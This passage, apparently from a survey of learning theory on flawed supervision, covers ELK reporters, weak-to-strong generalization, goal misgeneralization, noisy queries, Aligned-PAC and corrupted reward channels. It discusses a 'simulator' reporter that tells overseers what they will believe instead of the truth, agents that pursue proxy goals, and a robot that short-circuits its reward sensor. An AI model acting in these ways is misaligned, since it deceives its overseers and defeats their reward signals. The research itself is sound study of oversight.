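A penalty on computation, for example, can favour the simulator over the honest translator if the predictor's model of the world is large enough. Simulating a person takes computation, but the amount depends on the person, while the computation needed for translation grows with the predictor's model. Another penalty discourages the reporter from reading the predictor's last results, such as the finished video, because the translator could answer from earlier ones. This fails if a competent thief rigs the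 camera before deciding whether to steal. The predictor then computes that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe, so the penalty favours a reporter that answers from what people will believe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

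Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples show only that training could produce the simulator, not how likely that is. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* adds a general reason not to rely on simplicity. Someone who trusts Occam's razor should expect one of the shortest hypotheses that fit the data to be correct, but not necessarily the very shortest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) approaches the two reporters differently. It trains a language model on labels from overseers of varying quality, along with how good each overseer is, and then asks it for the answers an ideal overseer would give. No labels from an ideal overseer are available to check those answers.

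### Too little data or wrong data

Until the human labellers make a mistake, the problem is too little data. The two reporters fit the data equally well, and the true answer to one well-chosen question would separate them. After a mistake, the simulator fits better, and more labels from the same people only increase its advantage. An unlimited stream that contains the proxy's label for every case completely specifies the wrong function, because only the proxy fits all the data.

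This matters because the usual remedies for vague data no longer help. When several hypotheses fit the data, a designer might train many different models and act only where they agree. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* discusses such an algorithm. It keeps perhaps a hundred of the best hypotheses, outputs a prediction when they all agree, and requests feedback when they don't. Its guarantee holds only if at least one of the hundred is always right. If the feedback comes from the company's graders, the algorithm drops the target the first time the graders answer wrongly, and the remaining hypotheses may then agree on a wrong verdict.

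However, the argument that the learner settles on the proxy assumes that the learner can represent the proxy and that training continues until the learner reaches it. A designer can try to make the first assumption false by limiting the learner's capacity, or the second by stopping training early.

### Learners that cannot copy every error

Recent theory on both remedies mostly concerns *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker one (the supervisor) and becomes more accurate than it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels they learn from. In the simplest case, a student can represent only some functions and learns the one nearest to the supervisor's labels in mean squared error. It inherits the part of the supervisor's error that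 it can represent and removes the rest, but it also loses any part of the target that it cannot represent.

In one of their examples, whether the student improves on the supervisor depends on where the supervisor's error lies. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips with values 1 and −1, and let the supervisor's label be 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so even with unlimited data it learns 2u + z. If the target is u/2 + v, the student does worse, with a mean squared error of 4.25 against the supervisor's 3.25. If the target is −u/2 − v, the student does better, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25. The inputs and labels are the same in both cases, so the designer cannot tell from them whether training the student will help. Li and Cai show that the designer can find out from a limited number of correct labels.

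Limited capacity can therefore keep a student from converging to the proxy, however much data it receives. But this helps the student learn the target only if it can represent the target better than the supervisor's errors. More powerful students can represent more of both, and a student that can represent every function reproduces the supervisor's labels.

Early stopping works similarly, because a network learns some patterns sooner than others. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small image-recognition network, the student, that learns from the labels of a simpler network, the teacher. When data are abundant, the student corrects some of the wrong labels early in training, but further training can make it worse. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves for a linear model that a student whose training is suitably limited can filter out some of its teacher's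 noise and become more accurate than the teacher.

The student can be much more accurate than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. For a simple kind of target, and under an assumption about the random features, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error is ten times smaller, the student's is a hundred times smaller. The gain can be smaller or disappear if training stops at a different time or the target is more complicated.

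Several of these results rely on errors that differ from one teacher to another. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to surpass its teacher when it approximates an average over the teachers that different training samples might have produced. Averaging removes errors specific to one sample, but not errors that all these teachers share. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) concludes that, in its setting, a strong model that learns from biased weak labels does not converge to the target as the data grow. Mixing in the strong model's original training data doesn't generally help, because these data have their own bias.

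### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on unintended goals in neural networks examine the effect of too little training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

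The reward was correct on every training level. Both the proxy, "reach the end of the level", and the target, "get the coin", fitted all of these levels, and the training method favoured the proxy. When the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. Levels with a randomly placed coin separate the two goals, and an unlimited supply of them would be enough to identify the coin as the target.

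A network can learn the wrong goal even when its training data distinguish that goal from the right one. In a second game, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then placed it at random within a region around that corner, which they enlarged from one experiment to the next. Going to the corner no longer always earned the reward, but the agents kept going there until the region was quite large.

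Another maze experiment tested whether agents preferred colour or shape when the training data favoured neither. The agents learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, apparently because they had learned the colour rather than the shape. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still includes among its open problems how design choices such as the network's architecture and training method produce such preferences.

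### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a large early OpenAI study of wrong labels, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) investigated whether people could train models more capable than themselves, using small models in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

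The *performance gap recovered* measures how much of the difference between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels is made up by a student trained on the supervisor's labels. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it. In an image-recognition test, the supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time and the strong model with correct labels 74.9 per cent. The student reached 64.2 per cent, recovering 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or about 42 per cent of the gap.

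Students from the GPT-4 family of language models nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, while those only a little larger than their supervisors could recover more than 40 per cent. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 per cent. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that later work still finds a gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones.

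Burns and colleagues expected that with infinite data, a student trained simply to fit the weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly, and they did not take their results as evidence about that case. They saw signs of such imitation in their experiments. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the chatbot task and 15 more on the language tasks. Finding the peak required correct labels, so a designer without them could not use this method.

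Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered on language tasks rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The change adds an inductive bias towards what the student already represents well. This works if that is the target, but they warn that it may not be in future. Their students had little reason to have learned how small language models go wrong, whereas a very capable model will probably have learned a great deal about how people go wrong.

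To test that concern, they added the supervisor's label to the text of each question, so that the student could imitate the supervisor simply by reading the label. The average share recovered fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent without the confidence objective, and from around 80 per cent to about 5 per cent with it. In description-length terms, the student now had a very short rule for reproducing the supervisor's errors.

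### Random and systematic errors compared

Burns and colleagues also compared kinds of error while keeping the number of errors fixed. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of a language model that was answering science questions. The weak supervisors used some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could represent any supervisor's rule exactly. When trained on the supervisors' labels, the student did little better than the supervisors. When trained instead on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the student became far more accurate than those labels.

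Another comparison used errors made by flipping the labels of the longest questions. Students learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model, whereas with random errors their accuracy often improved throughout training. The company's graders go wrong on long answers, so their errors are closer to the ones based on length.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar difference for addition. The researchers trained a small model on numbers of up to 10 digits, then had it produce its own training examples for longer and longer numbers, up to 18 digits. At 19 digits, they replaced some correct sums with random numbers of the same length. The model could overcome these random errors, but it did worse when it learned from its own sums, even though about as many of them were correct. Unlike the random errors,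 its own mistakes usually began near the most significant digits, where the next round of training could reinforce them.

Systematic errors also occur in datasets that people have labelled. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examined a classifier trained to judge whether one text was consistent with another, using data with many wrong labels. Among the mislabelled examples, 58 per cent of the texts were consistent, but the classifier judged only 36 per cent to be so. It had probably learned the dataset's tendency to label too many texts inconsistent, though these percentages do not show that it copied individual errors.

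Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, come closest to a result about the limit. They consider a teacher that has to tell cows from camels and has seen most cows in pastures and most camels in deserts. They compare the share of atypical pictures (a cow in a desert, say) in the teacher's training data with the share in the pictures the teacher labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always surpasses the teacher once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

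The failure in this model depends on how well the teacher's experience matches the cases it labels, which a designer may not be able to choose. It does not come from limited capacity, since both teacher and student can represent the target. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on image benchmarks with several pairs of models. They improved the student by training it again on the examples where it was most confident. This method also relies on the student being confident mainly where it is right, and *Trust Functions* warns that weak labels can be confidently wrong when the cases change.

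### Finite runs and limits

These experiments all stopped after finitely many labels, and any finite set of results is compatible with convergence to the proxy, to the target or to neither. No experiment can therefore by itself confirm or refute a claim about the limit. An experiment can test a claim about a specific number of labels, such as "a student of this size will beat its supervisor after 100,000 labels", or a premise of a theoretical argument. For example, the description-length argument depends on the premise that networks copy errors more readily when the errors are easy to predict, and the comparisons at equal accuracy support that premise.

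Experimenters also have more than one limit to consider. If they give a network of fixed size more and more data, its capacity may always keep it from copying some errors. That protection may disappear if they enlarge the network along with the data, as developers usually do. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This may not mean that learners settle on the target in the second limit, because each student was trained on a limited amount of data. Burns and colleagues also suspect that future models will be much better at imitation.

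Steady success does not rule out a later change either. Suppose the Bayesian learner that starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight on the noisy target as on the proxy has only these two candidates. After 2,000 cases, it has seen the proxy err 200 times and has favoured the target's verdict each time. Within the next 200 cases, it switches permanently to the proxy, though an experimenter who stopped at 2,000 would have seen no sign of this in its verdicts.

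## Adding true examples, questions or further proxies

More verdicts from the same graders cannot break a tie between two candidates, and if the graders' errors follow a pattern, more verdicts only bring the learner closer to the proxy. The company therefore needs a different kind of information. It could pay an expert for correct verdicts, let the learner choose which answers the expert sees, or hire more graders in the hope that they misjudge different answers.

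### True examples and a partial program

If the expert judges every answer in turn, the learner receives an endless supply of true examples. These examples determine the target, but learning can still fail because no algorithm learns every total computable function, even from correct data. Also giving the learner a program for an imperfect proxy can sometimes make learning possible.

In 1991, Sanjay Jain and Arun Sharma studied this possibility as a model of scientists who run experiments but also start from an incomplete theory. Their learner receives true examples of a function f, together with a program that never contradicts f but may run for ever on some inputs. The program *conforms to f with density d* if the inputs on which it answers have density at least d. (If the share of answered inputs has no limit, its limit inferior counts.)

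Even a small density can make learning possible where examples alone are not enough. Take the blocks from k! to (k + 1)! − 1 again, and assign each block to a number x so that every x gets infinitely many blocks. For any total computable function f, let F equal f(x) throughout the blocks assigned to x. No algorithm can learn all these functions F from examples alone, because it could then learn every total computable f. Now add a program that conforms to F with density 0.01. Because late blocks are so long, the program must answer somewhere in each of them. We can therefore compute f(x) by running the program in parallel on all the numbers in x's blocks until it answers. This gives a program for F, which the learner can output as its only hypothesis without looking at any examples.

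Jain and Sharma showed that learners can learn more from programs with a higher density. To see why, let F equal f(x) at the multiples of 10 in x's blocks and 0 everywhere else. A program with a density above 0.9 must give an output on some multiple of 10 in every late block, so the same procedure works. A program with a density of exactly 0.9 can output 0 on all numbers that aren't multiples of 10 and give no output on the multiples. This program is the same for every f, so it doesn't help the learner.

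The learner's success also depends on how evenly the program's answers are spread. Let F equal f(x) only on runs of numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k − 1, with infinitely many runs for each x. The runs have density 0, so a program can answer with density 1 and still give no answer in any run. If the program instead answers on a positive share of every sufficiently long interval, it must answer somewhere in all but finitely many runs, and the learner succeeds.

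Even under this stronger condition, some classes remain unlearnable. Any class of functions can be encoded on the perfect squares by setting F(x²) = f(x) and F = 0 elsewhere. A program that answers 0 off the squares then conforms to F as well as could be required, but a learner could have written it without help. Using the criteria for anomalies, Jain and Sharma showed that some classes are learnable from examples alone if the final program may be wrong on up to k + 1 cases, but are not learnable even with the best partial program if it may be wrong on at most k.

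Jain and Sharma allow their programs to give no answer on some inputs, but never a wrong one. In the example where F equals f(x) throughout x's blocks, a program that always answers and sometimes errs is also enough, provided its errors have upper density below 1/2. The majority answer is then wrong in only finitely many blocks. The learner guesses that these all come before block b, and takes f(x) to be the majority answer in x's first block from b on. Whenever a true example contradicts this hypothesis, the learner increases b by one, which can happen only finitely often. The method fails at an upper density of 1/2, because if f takes only the values 0 and 1, a program that answers 0 on even numbers and 1 on odd ones is right half of the time whatever f is.

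### Programs that are right on most of a batch

Case, Kaufmann and colleagues (1997) studied a different kind of program that can give wrong answers in *Learning Recursive Functions From Approximations*. An *(m, n)-operator* for f takes any n different inputs and returns n values, at least m of which are correct. The learner receives a program for the operator and true examples of f.

If a proxy gave one fixed verdict per case and was right on at least m of any n cases, with m at least 1, it could be wrong on at most n − m cases in total. With any more errors, some batch of n cases would contain more than n − m of them. A learner with true examples would then only have to keep a short table of exceptions. An operator is harder to correct because its verdict on a case may depend on the rest of the batch, as when a teacher marks an essay more generously because the others in the pile are worse.

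If m is more than half of n, any two functions that fit the same operator differ on at most 2(n − m) inputs. As with error-correcting codes, if they differed on more, the operator would make more than n − m errors for one of the two functions on any batch containing 2(n − m) + 1 of those inputs. So the functions that fit the operator differ on only a few inputs, and true examples determine which of them is f. Yet no algorithm can learn every total computable function this way, even if the operator makes at most one error in a batch of a million.

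To show this for a given learner, we build a function f that is 0 except perhaps at certain test numbers, with only one test number z undecided at a time. We run the learner on the values before z, followed by more and more zeros. If it changes its hypothesis, we set f(z) = 0. If its hypothesis before z gives a value at z, we set f(z) to 0 or 1, whichever differs from that value. In either case, we then choose a new test number larger than any number used so far. If there are infinitely many test numbers, the learner never settles on a correct program. If neither case ever occurs for some z, f is 0 from z on, and the learner has settled on a program that never halts on input z.

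The operator runs this construction for as many steps as the largest number in its batch and returns the current values. Only the undecided test number can still change, so at most one value is wrong. (The learner must be given the operator's own program during the construction, which a standard theorem of computability theory, Kleene's recursion theorem, makes possible.)

A learner that tosses coins can do better. Case and colleagues proved that when m is more than half of n, one such learner can learn every total computable function with probability 1/(n − m + 1), and no higher. When m is at most half of n, no learner can do this with any positive probability. In the first case, the best probability depends only on the number of errors allowed per batch. It is 1/2 for an operator that is right on 2 of 3 inputs and for one that is right on 99 of 100, but only 1/3 for one that is right on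 98 of 100.

For narrower classes, they gave an exact test for whether one kind of operator is at least as useful as another. Every class learnable from (m, n)-operators is learnable from (m′, n′)-operators exactly when any (m′, n′)-operator on a small finite set of inputs can be converted into an (m, n)-operator. A finite search can decide whether this is possible. For example, an operator that is right on 3 of 4 inputs can be converted into one that is right on 2 of 3 by adding a fourth input to the batch and ignoring its value.

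### Questions for an expert

True examples of every case are hard to obtain, but one true verdict is enough to decide between two tied candidates if they differ on that case. For example, if the candidates are "even" and "even but not a multiple of 10" and the expert accepts 20, the target is "even".

With k candidates, the learner may need k − 1 questions. This happens in the earlier example, where each candidate rejects the numbers with a different remainder on division by k, because each number the expert accepts rules out only one candidate. In some other classes, one question can rule out many candidates. If each candidate accepts exactly the numbers below some limit, the learner can ask about 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the expert rejects one, then repeatedly halve the remaining range. But q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q candidates, so no fixed number of questions is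 enough when infinitely many candidates fit the proxy.

The learner may also never know that it can stop asking. For example, if the target is either the set of all numbers or a set missing exactly one, and the expert accepts every number the learner asks about, no finite series of answers can prove that none is missing.

An *equivalence query*, a more powerful kind of question, would settle this case at once. The learner submits a whole hypothesis, and the source either confirms it or returns a case on which it is wrong. If the learner submits the set of all numbers, the source must confirm it or name the missing number. A *membership query* is a question about a single case. An expert can usually answer membership queries, but to confirm a whole hypothesis, an expert would have to know that it is right on every case.

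### Missing answers and wrong answers

Experts cannot always answer membership queries either. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes how Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried to train a neural network on handwritten digits. Their algorithm's queries required people to classify blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and the answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

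Angluin and colleagues compared two kinds of unreliable source. One may answer "I don't know" but is otherwise right, and the other may give wrong answers. In both cases an adversary chooses which questions are affected, and repeating a question gets the same answer. There is a known limit on the number of affected questions, which also accounts for their length if it varies. Answers to equivalence queries are always correct.

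Their main example fits a marking rubric. Suppose n yes-or-no features describe each answer, and the target passes an answer if it has every feature on at least one of m lists. One list might be "states the theorem and checks its conditions", and another "derives the result in full". Adding a feature to an answer can never turn a pass into a fail. (Logicians call such a rule a monotone formula in disjunctive normal form.)

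If the rule has n features and m lists, and ℓ questions get the reply "I don't know", their algorithm finds the rule exactly with at most n(m + ℓ) membership queries and m + ℓ + 1 equivalence queries. With 20 features, 3 lists and 5 missing answers, the limits are 160 membership queries and 9 equivalence queries. With up to ℓ wrong answers instead, their analysis of a second algorithm gives a limit of m + (n + 1)ℓ + 1 equivalence queries, or 109 in the same example. The 9 and 109 are upper limits for particular algorithms, so they do not prove that wrong answers necessarily require twelve times as many equivalence queries.

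The second algorithm gives replies to equivalence queries priority over all other information. When the source returns an answer that the rule should have passed, the algorithm removes features from that answer one at a time, asking after each removal whether the result still passes, and adds the remaining features as a new list. Before asking, it checks whether an earlier reply to an equivalence query already settles the question. For example, if an answer passes, so does any answer with the same features and more. When the source returns an answer that the rule should have failed, the algorithm deletes every list that passed it. Each such reply corrects at least one wrong reply to a membership query, so the deletions eventually stop.

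Missing replies can also force a learner to ask many more questions, even when there is only one list. Suppose that a passing answer needs a particular 18 of the 20 features, and that the expert will not judge the 21 answers that lack at most one feature. Of the 190 answers that lack exactly two features, only one passes. A learner restricted to membership queries may therefore have to ask 189 more questions, even though Angluin and colleagues let its final rule treat the 21 unanswered cases in any way.

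When the final rule must be exactly right, wrong answers are at least as hard to handle as missing ones. A learner that can handle wrong answers can also handle missing ones by replacing each "I don't know" with an arbitrary answer. Fulk and Jain found the reverse for noisy streams. The result differs here because a wrong answer replaces the right one.

Angluin and colleagues left open whether every class learnable in polynomial time despite missing answers is also learnable in polynomial time despite wrong ones. They did find a class for which the number of queries needed with wrong answers is not bounded by any polynomial in the number needed with missing ones. Some classes, such as decision trees and finite automata, can absorb a finite list of exceptions without a large increase in the length of the rule. They proved that such a class can be learned despite wrong answers whenever it can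 be learned from correct ones, because an adversary that gives finitely many wrong answers is in effect truthfully describing another member of the class.

All the results that allow wrong answers assume correct replies to equivalence queries. The company could approximate an equivalence query by asking an auditor to look for an answer that the rule misjudges. If the auditor finds one, the reply is as good as a true label. If the auditor finds none, the rule may still be wrong on an answer that nobody examined.

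### Several texts with a reliable majority

The company might instead hire more graders. In the terms of formal learning theory, each grader supplies a text of pairs. *Learning from multiple sources of inaccurate data* (Baliga, Jain and Sharma, 1992) introduced a model in which a learner receives k texts, at least j of which are good. A good text has no more errors than a stated limit, and the other texts can contain anything. The learner does not know which texts are good.

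If more than half of the texts are good, the target is at least as identifiable from several texts as from one good text. Suppose two candidates both fit the whole collection. Each must have a majority of texts that are good for it, and any two majorities share at least one text. That text is good for both candidates, so it would not distinguish them on its own either.

Under the same condition, Baliga and colleagues found that an algorithm loses nothing if its final program must be exactly right. It can run the method for a single text on each text and look for j texts whose programs have stopped changing and do not contradict one another. At least one of these programs is correct, because the j texts must include a good one. The others may give no output on some inputs where the correct program does, but they never contradict it. A program that runs all j in parallel and returns the first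 output therefore computes the target. The learner can use penalty points to settle on one group of texts, as the learner for the distance condition did.

This method can fail if the final program is allowed up to d anomalies. Two programs from good texts may then be wrong in different places, and a program from a bad text may add more errors, so the combined program can have more than d anomalies. For suitable values of c and d, some classes are learnable with up to d anomalies from one text with at most c false pairs, but not from three texts of which only two are known to have so few.

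Merging three noisy texts shows how not knowing which texts are good can put the learner at a disadvantage. Suppose the learner keeps every pair that appears in at least two of the texts. It keeps all the correct pairs, since both good texts contain them. But the bad text can repeat every false pair from each good text, so the merged text may have 2c false pairs instead of c. If the good texts have finitely many errors with no stated limit, the merged text also has finitely many, so in that case too there is no disadvantage.

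### Requirements drawn from a distribution

A designer may also want proxies that measure different things. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. The car can improve its average score by predicting routine driving more closely while becoming more likely to hit a rare obstacle. They propose separate requirements, such as a limit on collisions in hazardous situations, so that success on one can't compensate for failure on another.

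Their framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, extends "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of learning from finite samples. PAC learning requires a learner's error to be small with high probability after a given number of random examples.

In Aligned-PAC learning, a proxy consists of a loss function, a distribution over cases and a threshold. A hypothesis violates the proxy if its average loss on that distribution is above the threshold. The proxies are drawn from a distribution T, which represents everything the designer wants. In the basic version, the learner samples some proxies from T and tries to minimise the probability that its hypothesis violates another proxy drawn from T. The *proxy complexity* is the number of proxies it has to sample, and the sample complexity is the total number of examples.

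The strongest results concern checking a finished hypothesis. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define its *mis-alignment gap* as its average squared excess over the thresholds across T, minus the same average across the training proxies. If losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, a number of fresh proxies proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate this gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A number of examples of the same order is also enough, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many proxies.

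A pass-or-fail check needs fewer. Suppose the company wants to detect any hypothesis whose true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5 per cent of requirements. It draws 185 fresh requirements, tests the hypothesis on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold for every requirement. Such a hypothesis passes with probability at most 1 per cent. A good hypothesis may also be rejected, especially if its true loss is close to some of the thresholds.

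These guarantees hold only if the company settles on the hypothesis before the check and draws the new requirements independently from T. If it uses a failed check to improve the hypothesis, it needs either fresh requirements for the next check or an analysis that accounts for reusing the old ones.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a training procedure called *proxy-boosting*. Each round trains a model on a weighted mixture of the sampled proxies, tests it on fresh examples, and raises the weights of the proxies on which it does badly. After enough rounds, the procedure returns a randomised system that picks one of the trained models each time. With high probability, this system satisfies every training proxy on average over its random choices. The proof assumes that a single hypothesis satisfies almost every requirement in T by some margin, and that training comes close to the best possible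 loss for every weighting that arises. The second assumption is demanding for neural networks because ordinary training methods do not guarantee it.

In general, it is not known how many training proxies a learner needs in order to satisfy unseen ones. There is a simple bound if the list of hypotheses is finite and the designer can measure each average loss exactly. With a million hypotheses, about 960 proxies are enough to ensure, with 99 per cent probability, that every hypothesis's violation rate on the sample is within 0.1 of its rate on T. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so it is of little use for a large neural network.

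Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose the requirements in T, but they warn that many may be near-duplicates and that the system may share blind spots with the learner. If every requirement in T is satisfied by any derivation that tired graders would pass, a hypothesis that produces such derivations violates none of them, and sampling more requirements from T can't reveal the problem.

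### Three graders and one target

The two-candidate example shows how much it matters whether proxies share their errors. The target is "even", and the rival is "even but not a multiple of 10". Grader A reverses the correct verdict on every multiple of 10, so its verdicts fit the rival perfectly.

Suppose grader B gives the wrong verdict on every multiple of 11, and grader C on every multiple of 13. A majority vote is wrong only on numbers divisible by at least two of 10, 11 and 13, which are 32 of every 1,430 numbers, or about 2.2 per cent. Since the two candidates differ on 10 per cent of numbers, the distance condition now holds and the target can be identified from the votes.

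The same thing happens in Aligned-PAC. Let each grader be a proxy, the loss be the rate of disagreement with that grader on numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1,429, and the threshold be 0.12.

| Candidate | Disagreement with A | Disagreement with B | Disagreement with C | Proxies violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Even" | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.077 | None |
| "Even but not a multiple of 10" | 0 | 0.173 | 0.162 | B and C |

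A learner trained only on A's verdicts would prefer the rival, and a check against B or C would expose the mistake.

Now suppose B and C are wrong on the multiples of 10, as A is. "Even" disagrees with each grader on 10 per cent of numbers and the rival disagrees with none of them, so both candidates satisfy all three proxies. The vote matches A's verdict, so the tie returns, and adding more graders with the same error would not break it. The same happens if only B shares A's error, because A and B outvote C on every multiple of 10.

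Random errors are less of a problem. If each grader is wrong on each answer with probability 0.1, independently of the other graders and of the answer, a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.028, but one grader would be enough given enough different answers. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that a learner with a finite list of candidates can choose the one that disagrees with the fewest labels, whenever the error rate is below one half. With an error rate of 0.1, the target disagrees with about 10 per cent of the labels, while a candidate that is wrong on 5 per cent of cases disagrees with about 14 per cent. They contrast this with errors chosen by an adversary, which make learning impossible for a wide range of classes once their rate reaches the error the designer is willing to accept.

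The company can also send an expert only the answers on which the graders disagree. If the three graders err on the multiples of 10, 11 and 13 respectively, the expert would see about 24 per cent of the numbers. The remaining verdicts would be wrong only when all three graders err together, which happens on one number in 1,430. If all three graders err on the multiples of 10 instead, they never disagree, so the expert would see nothing and one verdict in ten would be wrong. The graders would also never disagree if they were always right. To distinguish these two cases, the company would have to send the expert some answers on which the graders agree, including a multiple of 10.

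## Learning rewards from a faulty reward signal

So far, the learner has either received a stream of data or chosen questions for an expert. An agent that acts in the world influences its data through its actions, which determine where it goes and what it observes there. For example, a house robot that never enters the bathroom gets no data about bathrooms.

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent is in one of several *states* and chooses an *action*. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or each move, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *regret* of a policy after t steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for that world minus the expected total reward of this policy. If an agent learns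 to act well, its regret per step tends to 0.

### True and observed rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a second reward function to this model. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into an observed one. The true reward function is the target, the observed one is the proxy, and the states are the cases.

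In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward of 1, although the true reward is 0. The sensor shows the same value every time, so the robot learns nothing new by going back to the shower, just as having the company's graders mark an answer twice does not correct their errors.

The model has finitely many states and reward values, so there are only finitely many candidates for the true reward function. This removes the obstacles that came from infinite classes and uncomputable lists. The remaining questions are whether the observations determine the target and how well an agent can act if they do not.

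### Why no policy is safe against every corruption

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. A policy gets the same observations in both worlds, so it acts the same way. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

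Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the original world. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror world is then t − m. The regret of our policy is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem. For example, if the best policy collects 90 points in 100 steps and the worst collects 10, every policy has a regret of at least 40 in one of the two worlds.

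This result is stronger than showing that the target is unidentifiable, because an agent can sometimes act well without knowing it. If the robot stays in the shower, the shower's reward may be false, but if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be false and the shower's reward genuine.

A limit on the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem. Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1, at most two of them are corrupt, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. After exploring, the agent settles on one state, perhaps the one that shows 1. The same observations fit a world in which that state is really worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. In that world, the agent gets 0.9 less reward than it could at every step. The two candidate reward functions differ on only two states, so they are too close to tell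 apart when two states may be corrupt, as when the distance condition fails.

Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that maximises observed reward and, for almost any prior, for a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. An agent that chooses at random among the states with high observed reward is safer. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and high rewards are common, its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step, although it never finds out which states are corrupt.

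### Observing one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a robot that receives a false reward in the shower gets no evidence against it. In *decoupled* reinforcement learning, as Everitt and colleagues call it, the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

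Whenever the agent is in state s, it receives a report on a randomly chosen state s′. The report gives a reward for s′, or is blank if s offers no information about s′. Corruption is now a property of the state in which the agent receives the report. A corrupt state may give false reports on any state, including itself, while a sound state gives only true or blank reports.

The positive theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. It also assumes a known set of safe states that are never corrupt, and a known number q such that at most q of the other states are. The agent can then learn the true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

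- some safe state gives reports on s′;
- more than 2q states give reports on s′.

A report from a safe state is true. Among more than 2q reports, at most q are false, so the majority is right. The agent can collect all the reports by wandering at random. Once the Bayesian agent that failed before can learn the true rewards, its regret per step tends to 0.

Suppose the robot's world consists of a kitchen, a hall and a shower, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. At most one state is corrupt, so q = 1, and the robot knows of no safe states. In fact, the shower is corrupt.

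| Where the robot is | Report on kitchen | Report on hall | Report on shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |

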